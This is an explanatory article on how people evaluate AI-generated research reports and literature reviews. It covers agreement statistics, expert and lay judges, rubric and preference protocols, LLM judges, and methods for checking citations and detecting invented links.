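# Human assessment of AI-generated research reports and literature reviews

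## What a research report asks of the person judging it

A deep research agent is an AI system that plans searches, reads many sources and writes a long report with citations. OpenAI added one to ChatGPT in February 2025 under the name Deep Research, and people now use the name for all such systems. People ask them for literature reviews, market analyses, policy comparisons and other work that could take a person days. Someone then has to judge whether the report is good, and much of the information they need is not in the text.

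By late 2026 most of the large AI companies offer such a system. ChatGPT has one, and paying Claude users have the Research feature, which Anthropic's *Use research on Claude* describes as a series of searches that build on each other. In April, *Deep Research Max* (Haas and Tadepalli, 2026) announced two Google agents, a fast one and a more exhaustive one. Microsoft's Researcher tool has a mode in which GPT and Claude each write a full report on the same question. Perplexity sells a deep research product, and Elicit and Ai2's Asta specialise in scientific literature. The systems tested in *MiroEval* (2026) include Kimi, Doubao, DeepSeek and MiroThinker. There are also open models, such as the one trained for this purpose in *DR Tulu 2* (Chen, Faria and colleagues). Ordinary models with web search now write comparable reports, so the boundary of the class has blurred. *DRBench Pro* (Huang,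 Yan and colleagues, 2026) scored 16 configurations on how much relevant knowledge their reports covered. Claude Opus 5 with plain web search reached 57.0%, and OpenAI's o3 Deep Research reached 49.5%.

Human verdicts on these reports matter because readers act on them. Haas and Tadepalli suggest running the exhaustive agent overnight so that a team of analysts has due diligence reports by morning. OpenAI's user guide, *Deep research*, advises users to validate key claims and inspect the citations, which leaves the last check to the reader. Developers also train systems on human ratings and use human verdicts to validate LLM judges, the language models that score reports in place of people. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, surveyed 17 benchmarks and found that 12 rely on agreement with human scores for validation. When those scores are wrong, an LLM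 judge that agrees with them repeats the errors.

### From question to report

According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, the user describes the outcome they need and can limit the search to chosen websites or files. ChatGPT proposes a research plan, which the user can edit. While ChatGPT carries out the plan, the user can follow its progress and interrupt it. The finished report comes with a table of contents, a list of the sources used and a history of the research.

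The agent that produces the report works in a loop: it searches, reads, works out what is still missing and searches again. Most current systems are converging on this design, according to *AI for Auto-Research* (2026). *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) describes a version that divides the work among several agents. An orchestrator splits the question into tasks, each with a search query and a note on what to look for. Reader agents extract snippets from the documents with citations attached, and an aggregator merges the snippets for each task into a mini-report. The orchestrator then issues more tasks or, once it has enough material or has reached its computing limit, calls a writer agent, which composes the final text from the mini-reports. Because the writer agent works from summaries of extracts, the content of a sentence in the final report has been reworded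 several times, with the citation carried along each time.

Reports also omit some of what the agent retrieved. Huang and colleagues compared the material that seven models retrieved for 24 questions with the reports they wrote from it. Of the knowledge items fully present in the retrieved material, 47.0% were not fully present in the reports. Details far from the main topic were lost most often. Qwen3.8 Max, the best of the seven at keeping what it had found, retained 88.1% of the items one Wikipedia link away from the topic and 45.8% of those three links away. Someone who has only the report cannot tell whether the agent never found a missing fact or found it and left it out.

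Most of these reports are several thousand words long. In the same tests, Perplexity Sonar Deep Research averaged 8,987 words, o3 Deep Research 5,298, GPT-5.6 Sol 4,447 and Grok 4.5 only 1,732. Length depends on the product's settings as much as on the company or the model. A year earlier, in *ResearchRubrics* (2025), Perplexity's reports were the shortest of the three systems tested, at about 1,800 words. DeepSeek V4 Flash averaged 1,437 words after some 10 searches in one research framework, and 7,130 after 134 searches in another. The reports also contain many citations. Asta's literature reports are 1,500 to 4,000 words long and typically have 74 to 78 in-text citations, according to *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026). Even at two minutes per citation, checking them all would take about two and a half hours.

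### How such a report differs from a literature review

There are two main kinds of literature review. In a narrative review, a specialist chooses the literature by judgement and builds an account of the field from it. Readers who trust the selection do so because they trust the author. In a systematic review, the reviewers state their question, databases, search terms, dates, and rules for including or excluding studies, normally before they start. Usually two people screen the records independently, and the published review gives the number of records the search returned and the reasons for rejecting any that were read in full. Another team can repeat the search and check whether it finds the same studies.

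A deep research report often looks like a systematic review because it has many references and a record of searches, but it selects literature more like a narrative review, without a specialist whose reputation depends on the selection. The activity history shows what the agent did, but unless the user set rules for inclusion, the reader has no criteria to check it against. The selection also varies between runs. In tests of OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's tools, *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) repeatedly gave the same agent the same prompt and got markedly different reports, each with only a fraction of the available literature. The Asta study found no relationship between the number of relevant publications the system retrieved in its deep search and the number it cited. For half of the queries, the system cited more publications than the search had marked as relevant.

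*MetaSyn* (2026) tests whether agents can reproduce published meta-analyses, systematic reviews that pool numerical results across studies. Deep research agents returned fewer studies than simpler retrieval systems, but a higher share of them were correct. Systems that found more of the evidence were not consistently better at getting the direction of the conclusion right. So even a judge who knows the right answer can't assume that a report with a correct conclusion covers all the relevant literature.

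### What the page shows and what it hides

A careful reader can judge a report's clarity, structure, relevance to the question and internal consistency from the text alone, though contradictions between distant pages take patience to find. The reader has to look outside the report to judge whether its claims are true, whether the cited sources support them and whether it omits anything important. The *DEER* benchmark (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar division between criteria that require judging the whole document and criteria that require checking single claims against outside sources.

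An invented paragraph makes the difference concrete:

> Brighter street lighting reduces burglary. In a trial across 40 neighbourhoods, burglaries fell by 21% after the city installed new lamps (source A). The effect was larger in streets with little passing traffic (source B). Cities with limited budgets should therefore light quiet streets first.

The sentences are clear and on topic, and the recommendation follows from what precedes it. But suppose the judge opens source A and finds the 21%, along with a 19% fall in neighbourhoods that got no new lamps. The figure is accurate, but the trial barely supports the claim that lighting reduces burglary. Suppose also that source B is a survey of how safe residents feel, with no data on burglaries. Source B would then not support the claim it is cited for, though the claim might still be true and another study might show it. A judge may therefore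 have to assess both whether a claim is true and whether the cited source supports it.

The opening sentence has no citation, so a checker who looked only at cited sentences would skip it, even though it is the paragraph's main claim and depends on source A. Han and colleagues deal with this by tracing each uncited claim back to the earlier sentences it relies on and checking it against their citations. Finally, suppose a larger trial, published later, found no effect. Nothing in the paragraph indicates this, and a judge who read both sources in full might still never learn of the trial. Huang and colleagues make the same point about automatic checks of factual accuracy, which can catch unsupported statements but cannot penalise missing knowledge.

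Systems do better on visible properties, such as format and style, than on some of the others. In tests by Han and colleagues, five deep research systems scored between 7.1 and 7.5 out of 10 for format and style, but between 4.2 and 4.8 for fulfilling an expert's request. In *LiveResearchBench*, Wang, Ming and colleagues (2025) found that good presentation was only weakly correlated with consistency or with attaching citations to claims. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 81.9 out of 100 for presentation and 50.8 for linking its claims to sources. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the worst presentation of 17 systems and the best consistency. LLM judges scored these 2025 models, so the exact numbers matter less than the gap, which appears again in Han and colleagues' tests of newer systems. Good organisation is therefore only weak evidence that a report is well founded.

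### Four ways of giving a verdict

In a pairwise preference, the judge reads two reports on the same question and chooses the better one, or declares a tie. Hwang and colleagues had experts rank three reports at a time with gold, silver and bronze medals, then split each ranking into three pairs. Pairwise comparison suits open-ended questions because nobody has to define a perfect answer, but the choice alone doesn't show the judge's reasons. The experts also rated separate qualities of the reports. One expert's preferences most closely followed their own ratings of relevance and coverage, while another expert gave much more weight to whether citations supported the claims.

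A numerical rating puts a single report on a scale. The same experts used a five-point scale to say whether a report covered everything they had expected. Researchers can average ratings and compare them across questions if judges use the scale the same way, but one person's 4 may be another's 3. A single number can also hide opposite strengths. On a question about the film producer Lew Grade, Huang and colleagues gave reports by Perplexity and Grok 4.5 nearly equal overall scores, 38.8 and 40.3. Perplexity's report explored a few directions in depth (breadth 27.3, depth 55.2), while Grok's touched on many (breadth 54.5, depth 29.8).

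In rubric scoring, the judge applies a written list of criteria item by item instead of giving an overall impression. Han and colleagues use the same 101 items for every report, while Huang and colleagues generate a separate list for each question, averaging about 306 items. Rubrics make the verdict easier to explain and dispute, but it depends on what the items check. A report that gave two wrong figures would still pass this checklist item from Wang and colleagues: "Does the report provide the market size for 2024 and 2025?"

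Claim-by-claim checking is the only one of the four that requires the judge to open the sources. The judge follows the citations for selected statements and decides whether the sources support them. Measures based on these decisions include citation precision (the share of citations that support their claims) and citation recall (the share of claims that their citations fully support). With 70 or more citations in a report, judges usually check a sample, and the choice of sample affects the result. Hwang and colleagues let their experts choose five to eight central claims per report, and the LLM judge's citation scores agreed with the experts' in 50% to 63% of comparisons. In a follow-up where both assessed the same claims, agreement rose to 69% for citation recall and 75% for citation precision.

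### Measuring whether judges agree

If two competent people reach opposite verdicts on the same report, neither verdict can carry much weight alone. Studies therefore report inter-annotator agreement, and they do so in several ways that are easy to confuse. Suppose two judges each compare 20 pairs of reports, one from system X and one from system Y, with these results:

| | Judge 2 prefers X | Judge 2 prefers Y |
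|---|---|---|
| **Judge 1 prefers X** | 12 | 3 |
| **Judge 1 prefers Y** | 3 | 2 |

Percentage agreement is the share of pairs on which they gave the same verdict: 14 out of 20, or 70%. Part of this would happen by luck. Each judge preferred X in 15 cases out of 20, and two people who chose X at random three times in four would agree in 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5% of cases. Cohen's kappa, the usual chance-corrected measure, is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could have been:

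κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.70 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.20

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, so 0.20 is poor, even though 70% agreement seemed respectable. Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to larger groups of judges and to numerical scales.

The two judges nevertheless agree completely about the systems, since each has X winning 15 to 5. Their disagreements over single reports run in both directions and cancel out in the totals. A company choosing which product to buy needs this system-level agreement, but someone with a single report needs report-level agreement, and high agreement about systems is little evidence of that.

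With more than two systems, researchers compare whole rankings by rank correlation. If one judge orders four systems A, B, C, D and another orders them A, C, B, D, they agree on five of the six possible pairs and disagree on one. Kendall's tau is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, or (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. It ranges from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones, and a variant called tau-b adjusts for ties. Spearman's rho, another common measure, is calculated from the difference between each system's two ranks and is 0.80 for the same lists.

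Hwang and colleagues compared an LLM judge with experts on reports from six systems and found a tau-b of 0.40 at the system level and 0.25 at the report level. Leaving out one system, Elicit, whose reports the study had reformatted, raised the system-level figure to 0.70. Such jumps are expected with so few systems, because swapping two neighbours in a ranking of six changes tau by 0.13.

The experts in that study agreed on 55.0% of pairs. They had three possible verdicts, so chance agreement would be about 33% if all three were equally common, and kappa would be roughly 0.3. The agreement rate depends heavily on how ties are counted. The study reports 82.9% agreement when cases where only one expert declared a tie get half credit, but half credit for all of the remaining 45% could raise agreement to 77.5% at most. The reported figure seems to give those cases full credit instead.

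Comparisons between studies need the same care. The survey by Hwang and colleagues lists agreement between human judges of 84% for one benchmark and a kappa of 0.87 for another. These numbers are not directly comparable, because with two equally common verdicts a kappa of 0.87 corresponds to about 94% agreement. Agreement also depends on which reports are judged. It rose substantially when Hwang and colleagues narrowed their comparison to three systems of clearly different quality. Han and colleagues report 79% pairwise agreement between pairs of experts who rated 45 reports. The gap between this and 55% may mean that their experts had clearer standards, or only that the reports were easier to tell apart.

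## Choosing the judges and the question they answer

In a human evaluation, the choice of who reads the reports and the choice of what to ask them depend on each other. Readers without background knowledge can say which of two reports is easier to follow. They will also answer a question about accuracy, but nobody looking at the form can tell their answer from that of someone who checked.

### Lay readers and experts

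Research on this began with much shorter texts, before deep research agents existed. *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) tested whether people penalise false statements in AI answers. GPT-4 answered 40 general questions in twelve versions each. Some versions were correct, some contained factual errors, and some were factually correct but had spelling or grammar mistakes. Each kind was written at about 100 words and at about 50. One answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day to deal with stress. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, 377 crowd workers compared the answers in pairs. Twenty people with master's degrees judged a sample of 200 of the same comparisons.

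Wu and Aji converted the verdicts into Elo ratings, as used in chess, where the gap between two ratings gives the expected score. Among the 100-word answers, the crowd's verdicts gave correct answers a rating of 1091 and answers with about three major errors 1025. A correct answer would therefore be expected to take about 59% of the points against one with major errors, counting a tie as half a point. The graduates' verdicts gave ratings of 1162 and 892, which raises that share to about 83%. The crowd also rated answers with major errors slightly above correct answers with bad grammar, at 1025 to 1015, while the graduates rated the ungrammatical answers far higher, at 1108 to 892.

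Wu and Aji call the graduates experts, but the graduates were not specialists in the subjects they judged. Wu and Aji selected them for having a degree from an English-speaking country, and deliberately chose questions that need no special knowledge. The gap between the groups is therefore probably due more to how carefully they read than to what they knew about the subjects. The graduates' ratings are also less certain, because some versions appeared in only 28 of their comparisons.

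Wu and Aji asked judges for separate verdicts on accuracy, helpfulness and language, expecting that they would then stop trading one against another. GPT-4, acting as a judge, became much better at penalising factual errors. The crowd workers did not improve significantly, and people asked specifically about accuracy still need the knowledge and patience to check it.

For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired 13 specialists with a degree and working experience in biology, physics, chemistry, economics, law, computing or history. The specialists compared 140 pairs of answers, some written by people and some by GPT-3, to questions from Reddit, and explained each choice in a paragraph. Agreement was moderate in fields with more than one specialist, with Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for any number of judges) ranging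 from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history. Xu and colleagues did not treat the disagreements as mistakes. The specialists valued different properties of an answer, and an overall verdict lets each of them decide how much each property counts.

Xu and colleagues then compared 50 of these explanations with 50 that crowd workers had written for WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI project. The specialists mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and the crowd workers 20 times. Completeness was the deciding factor for specialists in 12 cases and for crowd workers in 6. Crowd workers more often based their decision on conciseness or specific detail. Both groups cited ease of understanding equally often, and it was the most common deciding factor for each. The comparison is rough because the two groups saw different questions and answers, and the specialists' explanations were about three times as long, which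 left more room to mention everything. But some of the specialists' remarks required knowledge that neither answer contained. For example, one specialist pointed out that both answers to a question about why people go bald on the top of the head had left out genetics.

Neither study shows how lay readers would judge a modern report, because the answers were at most a few hundred words long and the models are now obsolete. Typical faults have also changed. In an initial analysis, Hwang and colleagues found that deep research systems strayed off topic more often than they invented things. Lay readers may well notice digressions, but a report with 70 citations gives them far more to check than Wu and Aji's crowd had, and its errors are likely to be subtler than the one about ten cups of coffee. Hwang and colleagues describe their study as the first to examine how annotators' expertise affects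 the evaluation of deep research, but they compared two degrees of expertise and included no lay readers.

### Near-experts, deep experts and an LLM judge

In this study from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), Hwang and colleagues examined whether the institute's automatic benchmark, ScholarQA-CS2, scores reports as experts would. The benchmark consists of real users' questions about computer science. An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scores each report for relevance, coverage, citation precision and citation recall, and the overall score is the average of the four. The researchers recruited five annotators through the freelance site Upwork. Four had PhDs and one had a master's degree. Four were computer scientists, and the fifth was a mathematician who had annotated computer science before. The reports came from OpenAI, Perplexity, Elicit, the open system STORM and two Ai2 systems, and were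 all converted to one format.

The annotators worked in three settings:

- **Random questions.** Annotators received questions at random, read three reports on each and ranked them by personal preference. The 200 rankings yielded 600 pairwise judgements, and two annotators covered every comparison.
- **Near-experts.** The four computer scientists each judged five questions that they had marked as within or near their own field. Before ranking the reports, they flagged irrelevant paragraphs, rated coverage and checked citations. This gave 60 pairwise judgements on 20 questions.
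- **Deep experts.** All five annotators wrote five questions each on topics they knew intimately, ideally from their own research, and then did the same tasks as the near-experts. This gave 75 pairwise judgements on 25 questions.

On the random questions, the LLM judge agreed with the annotators on 51.6% of pairs, almost as often as the annotators agreed with each other (55.0%). Other judge models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed with the annotators on between 51.5% and 57.1% of pairs, so the low agreement was not specific to one model.

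The judge's ratings matched the annotators' more closely for systems than for single reports, but averaging across reports does not remove a consistent difference in how they rate one system. The judge ranked Elicit second of six, while the annotators ranked it fifth.

The annotators' agreement with each other rose to 73.1% when they compared only the best and worst systems, but was 55.3% when they compared only the two best. Low agreement can therefore mean that the reports were about equally good, so an evaluator testing the judges' competence should include some pairs that clearly differ in quality.

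The near-expert and deep-expert settings show how much depends on the question. After the detailed tasks, each annotator had given both an overall preference and separate verdicts on the four qualities. Hwang and colleagues compared the LLM judge's scores with both:

| LLM judge's score | Agreement with overall preference: near-experts | Deep experts | Agreement with verdict on the same quality: near-experts | Deep experts |
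|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 31.7% | 22.7% | 43.3% | 54.7% |
| Coverage | 25.0% | 25.3% | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| Citation precision | 53.3% | 49.3% | 50.0% | 50.7% |
| Citation recall | 43.3% | 49.3% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Overall score | 65.0% | 57.3% | 66.7% | 58.7% |

An overall preference is a poor test of any single quality, and the coverage row is the most striking example. The judge's coverage scores agreed with the experts' overall preferences 25% of the time, which is below chance, and someone who made only that comparison might well discard the scores. But agreement was 58% to 60% when the same experts judged directly how well each report covered what they expected, so their overall preferences had depended on other things.

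Asking directly did not help with citation precision, partly because the experts and the judge had checked different claims. In the follow-up, 15 other researchers assessed 80 claims that the judge also assessed. When a researcher and the judge disagreed about whether a claim was fully supported, the researcher was stricter 85% of the time.

### Why closer expertise can lower agreement

The LLM judge's overall scores matched the near-experts' preferences in 65.0% of pairs, but the deep experts' in only 57.3%. This seems surprising, because people who know a subject well should make fewer careless mistakes, and less noise in their verdicts should raise agreement.

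But removing mistakes raises agreement only if both parties would then reach the same verdict. Suppose a report says that method A outperforms method B and cites a well-known paper. A near-expert and the LLM judge both find the statement in the paper and accept the claim. A deep expert remembers that the paper tested an outdated version of B, and marks the claim as only partly supported. The deep expert now disagrees with the judge because of knowledge that the judge did not use. Hwang and colleagues give a similar explanation for the fall in agreement on citation recall from 63.3% to 53.3%. They say that people who know the literature have more specific expectations of how much support a claim needs. They conclude that an LLM judge can stand in for a general researcher but not yet for a deep expert.

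Agreement with the automatic judge on relevance rose from 43.3% among near-experts to 54.7% among deep experts, so greater expertise does not always reduce agreement. Hwang and colleagues asked the experts to reconsider 151 passages where they and the judge had differed on relevance, and showed them the judge's reasons where it had given any. Both groups insisted on their original answer in only 15% to 17% of cases. In the rest, near-experts were more inclined to switch to the judge's answer, and deep experts to call the difference a matter of opinion. A near-expert who has seen the model's reasoning is therefore no longer an independent check on it, which is a good reason to hide automatic scores from human judges until they have given their own.

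All this is plausible, but five annotators are too few to establish it. Near-experts agreed with the judge on 39 of 60 pairs, and deep experts on 43 of 75. Even if every pair were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about 16 percentage points either way, twice the difference. The pairs are not independent, because each ranking of three reports produces three of them. One person could also have changed the result. If one near-expert had agreed with the judge on five fewer of their 15 pairs, the near-expert figure would have been 56.7%, slightly below that of the deep experts.

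The two settings differed in more than expertise. The deep experts judged questions they had written themselves, the mathematician joined them, and FutureHouse's Falcon system replaced Elicit, which Ai2 could not access. Elicit's reports had been a persistent source of disagreement with the judge, so replacing it should, if anything, have raised agreement. The effect of the new questions is harder to guess. Only one person judged each question in these settings, so the study provides no evidence on whether two deep experts on the same topic would agree, which matters a great deal for deciding how many experts to hire. The study also does not cover medicine, law or any other field where standards of evidence differ from those of computer science.

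Hwang and colleagues acknowledge the small pool but still call the effect of expertise significant. The evidence for the effect of the question is stronger because the effect exceeds 30 percentage points for coverage, appears in both settings, and is measured by comparing the same people's verdicts on the same reports.

### Votes, ratings, ranks and dimensions

Other recent projects have asked their judges quite different questions. *Deep Research Comparator* (2025) describes a platform that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Amazon built for side-by-side votes. A user enters a question, and two anonymous agents work on it while their intermediate steps appear on the screen. The user then votes for one report, a tie or "Both are bad". Users can also vote up or down on any passage they highlight in a report and on each step of the agents' work. Seventeen university students and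 industry researchers tried the platform with 176 questions of their own, comparing GPT Researcher, Perplexity Deep Research and a simple agent the team had built.

The highlights show where a judge found something good or bad, which a vote for the whole report does not. But the 593 passage votes come to fewer than two per report, and a passage without a vote may be unremarkable or unread. The votes on steps are also hard to interpret. GPT Researcher won the comparison of reports but had the lowest approval for its steps, about 75%, against about 90% for each of the others. The developers suspect that its progress messages were too abstract and disordered for people to follow. If so, the annotators were judging how the agent described its work, and their votes are weak evidence of the quality of its research.

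The team also gave the annotators four fixed questions to measure consistency. Agreement was relatively low, which the developers attribute to the small number of questions and the similar quality of the three agents. Ai2's result makes the second explanation credible. The developers expect that progress in specialised fields may require expert annotators as agents improve, while votes from a broader public will remain useful for learning what general users want.

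For *DRBench Pro*, Huang and colleagues had ten PhD-level annotators rate 72 reports, which six systems had written on 12 questions from different domains. For each question, three annotators rated all six reports from 1 to 10 on breadth, depth and overall quality. They did not know which system had written a report, how the automatic metrics had scored it or what the other two annotators thought. The human score was the average across the three annotators.

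This design accounts for differences in how people use a scale. Because the same three people rated all six reports on a question, a strict rater lowered all six scores together. Huang and colleagues then compared how the automatic and human scores ranked the six reports within each question. The rank correlations were high (Kendall's tau between 0.70 and 0.75).

The averages conceal how far the raters differed. A report rated 9, 6 and 3 has the same average as one rated 6 by all three, although a reader would want to know why one expert gave the first report a 3. Huang and colleagues give no agreement figure for these ratings, but they report a kappa of 0.84 over 3,695 decisions on a narrower task, in which annotators decided whether a report stated a particular piece of knowledge fully, partly or not at all. This doesn't show similar agreement on breadth or depth, because rating those requires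 a view of what the report could have contained. The annotators' knowledge of the subjects also varied. Ten people supplied three raters for each of 12 domains, an average of 3.6 domains per person, so many of the ratings probably came from people outside their own field.

Ranking requires less of judges than rating, because they need only put the reports in order. In *QUEST*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared an open deep research model they had trained with agents from OpenAI, Google and Tongyi. Four annotators ranked the systems' reports on 100 tasks, with the systems' names hidden and the order randomised. OpenAI's agent had the best average rank, 1.83, followed by Google's with 2.09, the new model with 2.29 and Tongyi's with 3.79.

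Average ranks depend on the competition. A rank of 2.29 means that, on average, 1.29 of the other three reports placed higher. If there were no ties, the new model therefore won 57% of its pairwise comparisons, but the figures imply that it won only between 35% and 46% of those against OpenAI's and Google's agents. The overall figure is higher because Tongyi's agent lost nearly all of its comparisons. Reporting the pairwise results separately would have made this clear.

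The annotators were asked to produce a single ranking based on readability, insight, comprehensiveness and how well each report followed the instructions. Factual accuracy and citation quality were not on the list, so the ranking is useful evidence of which reports people liked but much weaker evidence of which ones they could have relied on. The ranking also does not show how each annotator weighed the four criteria, and the experts at Ai2 differed considerably on such weights even when they had the same instructions. In their account of this experiment, Xie and colleagues do not describe the annotators' background or how far they agreed.

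*ReportLogic* (Zhao, Huan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed instructions of the four. It examines whether readers can follow and check a report's reasoning. Three trained annotators compare two reports on eight dimensions before giving an overall verdict, and the majority decides. Three dimensions concern the whole document: whether it takes a clear position on the question, whether its sections support that position and whether its statements are compatible. Two concern the flow of the text, including whether it explains new concepts before using them. The last three concern the argument: whether the evidence is sufficient and relevant, whether the report states how the evidence leads to the conclusion, and whether it admits exceptions and uncertainty.

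Zhao and colleagues tested how much such guidance matters. Fleiss' kappa for the annotators' overall verdicts was 0.37 with no rubric, 0.67 with general definitions of the eight dimensions, and 0.71 with a rubric written for the particular question and the two reports. Claude 4.5 Sonnet generated these specific rubrics, which included a pointed question for each dimension, directions to the relevant passages, and examples of good and bad practice. Most of the gain came from providing shared definitions, which takes far less work than writing a new rubric for every pair.

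The rise in kappa looks larger than the rise in raw agreement, which went from 70% to 82%. Chance agreement, calculated from these two measures, was about 53% without a rubric and 37% with the specific one. Without a rubric, the annotators presumably chose one or two of the possible answers most of the time.

Even with the specific rubric, annotators agreed much less about internal consistency (0.42) than about the sufficiency of evidence (0.78). A contradiction may involve two sentences many pages apart, and a judge who misses either one won't notice it.

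Higher agreement does not by itself make the verdicts more correct. A rubric that directs three judges to the same passages will make them agree more, even if the report's worst fault is elsewhere. When a language model writes the rubric, the criteria it chooses also shape the human verdict. Experts do not necessarily object to this. Hwang and colleagues showed their annotators three rubrics for each of 25 questions and asked which was best for the comparison they had just made. Rubrics that an LLM compiled from a pool of reports won 70% of their contests, those an LLM wrote from its own knowledge won 40%, and those people wrote won 28%. But a rubric compiled from existing reports cannot include a point missing from all of them, so judges should have a place to record problems the rubric does not mention.

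### Judges who have already answered the question

In July 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, by Kirgis and colleagues, introduced a method called shadow evaluation. An AI agent works on the central question of a good paper that has not yet been published, and the paper's authors then grade what the agent produces. They are the closest possible experts on the question because they have just spent months answering it.

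They adopted it because the alternatives seemed unsatisfactory. Tasks with answers a computer can check exclude open-ended research. Blind peer review covers such research, but reviewers are overstretched, their decisions depend partly on luck, and many of their reviews are poor. An author knows which approaches fail and which results would count as progress. The agent also cannot find the answer on the web, because the paper is unpublished.

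Kirgis and colleagues tried the method on two papers under submission to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They completed all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. The researchers who wrote the two papers unambiguously rejected the agents' work. The verdict would have been much more favourable if they had judged only whether the code ran and the experiments finished.

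Authors are not neutral judges. They have a particular answer in mind and may undervalue a sound approach that differs from their own. They may also have an interest in finding that a machine could not replace them. This bias probably mattered little in these two cases, because the agents did not get far enough for the verdict to depend on taste. In a closer case, it would be sensible to add a specialist who had no part in the paper. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the agents had to produce new findings, which is harder than reviewing existing ones. The method would transfer easily to literature reviews. Researchers preparing a review could judge an agent's report on the same question before their own review appeared.

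### Matching the judge and the question to the purpose

Asking judges for a blind preference between reports on the same question works well enough for ranking systems, because individual quirks partly cancel out over many comparisons. Hwang and colleagues recommend preferences for this purpose only. The judges should resemble the system's users. If those users are general researchers, near-experts may be better judges than deep experts, whose particular standards other users do not share. If they are members of the public, lay readers can say which report they find more useful, but Wu and Aji's results are a reason not to treat their preference as a measure of accuracy.

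The number of comparisons matters more here than the depth of each one. It takes about 400 independent comparisons to distinguish a system that wins 55% of the time from one that is equal to its rival. *Deep Research Comparator* divided 176 questions among three pairs of agents, or about 59 per pair, which is enough to detect only a large difference. Spreading the comparisons over many questions is better than having many judges read the same few reports, although some overlap is necessary to measure agreement between judges. Developers who publish a ranking should give the result for each pair of systems, because one weak competitor can inflate the others' overall win rates.

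To diagnose a single report, an evaluator needs a separate verdict on each quality, with the passages that led to it. The eight dimensions of Zhao and colleagues suit a report whose argument is in doubt, but they exclude factual accuracy by design, so the evaluator also needs to have the sources checked. A general reader can assess clarity and organisation, while coverage requires someone who knows the field. The evaluator should keep each person's verdict and reasons instead of averaging the verdicts. If one expert considers the evidence thin and another does not, whoever revises the report needs to know which claims each had in mind.

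A question about a specific decision, such as "Would you move the budget as section 4 recommends, on this evidence?", is more useful for deciding whether to rely on a report than a comparison or a rating. The better of two reports may still be unusable, and of the formats above only the platform from Carnegie Mellon and Amazon lets a judge say so. A report can also get high marks for breadth or readability without being reliable enough to act on. To answer the question about the budget, the judge has to find the claims the recommendation depends on and open their sources, which none of the four protocols requires. A deep expert is the best person to ask. A near-expert can still check whether the sources support the claims, but may be less accurate when a report is even slightly outside their speciality.

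Organisations that expect to use an agent regularly could test it first, borrowing from Kirgis and colleagues. They could give it several questions that their own staff have recently answered in unpublished work, then ask those staff whether they would have accepted each report from a colleague. The results would apply to similar questions and to the version of the agent tested.

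## Checking claims against their sources

To check a report's claims against their sources, a reviewer works in a fixed order, picking the claims, confirming that each cited source exists, finding the relevant passage, deciding whether it supports the whole claim, and then looking for better evidence against the claim. Software can do much of the work of confirming that sources exist, but deciding what they support takes someone who understands the subject. In one careful test, specialists working unaided still got about four in ten verdicts wrong.

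### Picking the claims

A long report can contain hundreds of checkable claims, so a judge can usually check only a sample. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) rates the importance of claims from 1 to 5. Removing a level 5 claim would break the report's argument, while a level 1 claim is off topic. Its example sampling plan takes 40% of the sample from level 5, 35% from level 4, 20% from level 3 and 5% from level 2. Within each level, the plan favours claims that an AI checker has marked as doubtful. A judge without such a checker can start from the report's recommendations and work back to the claims they depend on.

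Sampling this way finds serious errors efficiently, but it exaggerates how common errors are in the whole report. Estimating the error rate requires a random sample.

The judge also has to decide what counts as one claim. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of AI answers about politics and current events, breaks each answer into single assertions that make sense alone and are specific enough to check. *DeepFact* treats each sentence as one claim and counts it as unsupported if any part of it is unsupported. If a sentence makes three assertions and one is false, the first method counts one error in three claims, and the second counts one error in one claim.

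It may also be unclear which claims a citation covers. A marker at the end of a paragraph could apply to the last sentence or to all of them. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of clinical answers, measured the share of claims that had a citation, using narrower and wider rules for how far the citation could be from the claim. For GPT-4.1 mini, the share rose from 47.7% under the narrowest rule to 86.3% under the widest. For Claude Opus 5, it rose only from 97.9% to 98.3%. Judges of the same report should agree on a rule before they start. The guidelines in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) tell annotators to look at the surrounding sentences and the reference list as well as the markers in the sentence itself.

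### Confirming that the source exists

A dead link may point to a page that has since disappeared or to one that the model invented. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) distinguishes the two by looking up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. An archived copy shows that the page once existed. If there is none, the address was probably invented, although the archive has gaps. Across ten Google, OpenAI and Anthropic systems, all since superseded, 5% to 18% of links were dead, and 3% to 13% of all links were dead and had no archived copy. For OpenAI's deep research agent, the figures were 10.1% and 3.5%, so about two thirds of its dead links had once led to real pages.

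Many publishers' websites also block automated requests, and a careless checker could mistake the blocked pages for dead links. Rao and colleagues excluded these cases and found, using a real browser, that 99.7% of such pages were live. They then gave three models a tool for checking links, and fewer than 1% of the links in the final answers were broken.

For academic references, the judge can search for the title, authors or identifier in a bibliographic database, but these searches can give wrong results. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), the first automated check counted temporary database failures as missing records and overestimated fabrication more than tenfold. After correction, only about 35 of the 4,863 identifiers cited by biomedical agents (0.7%) did not exist. An automated judge found that 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper, though non-experts who spot-checked its work flagged fewer cases.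 Even when an identifier works, the judge should still check that the paper's title and authors match those in the report.

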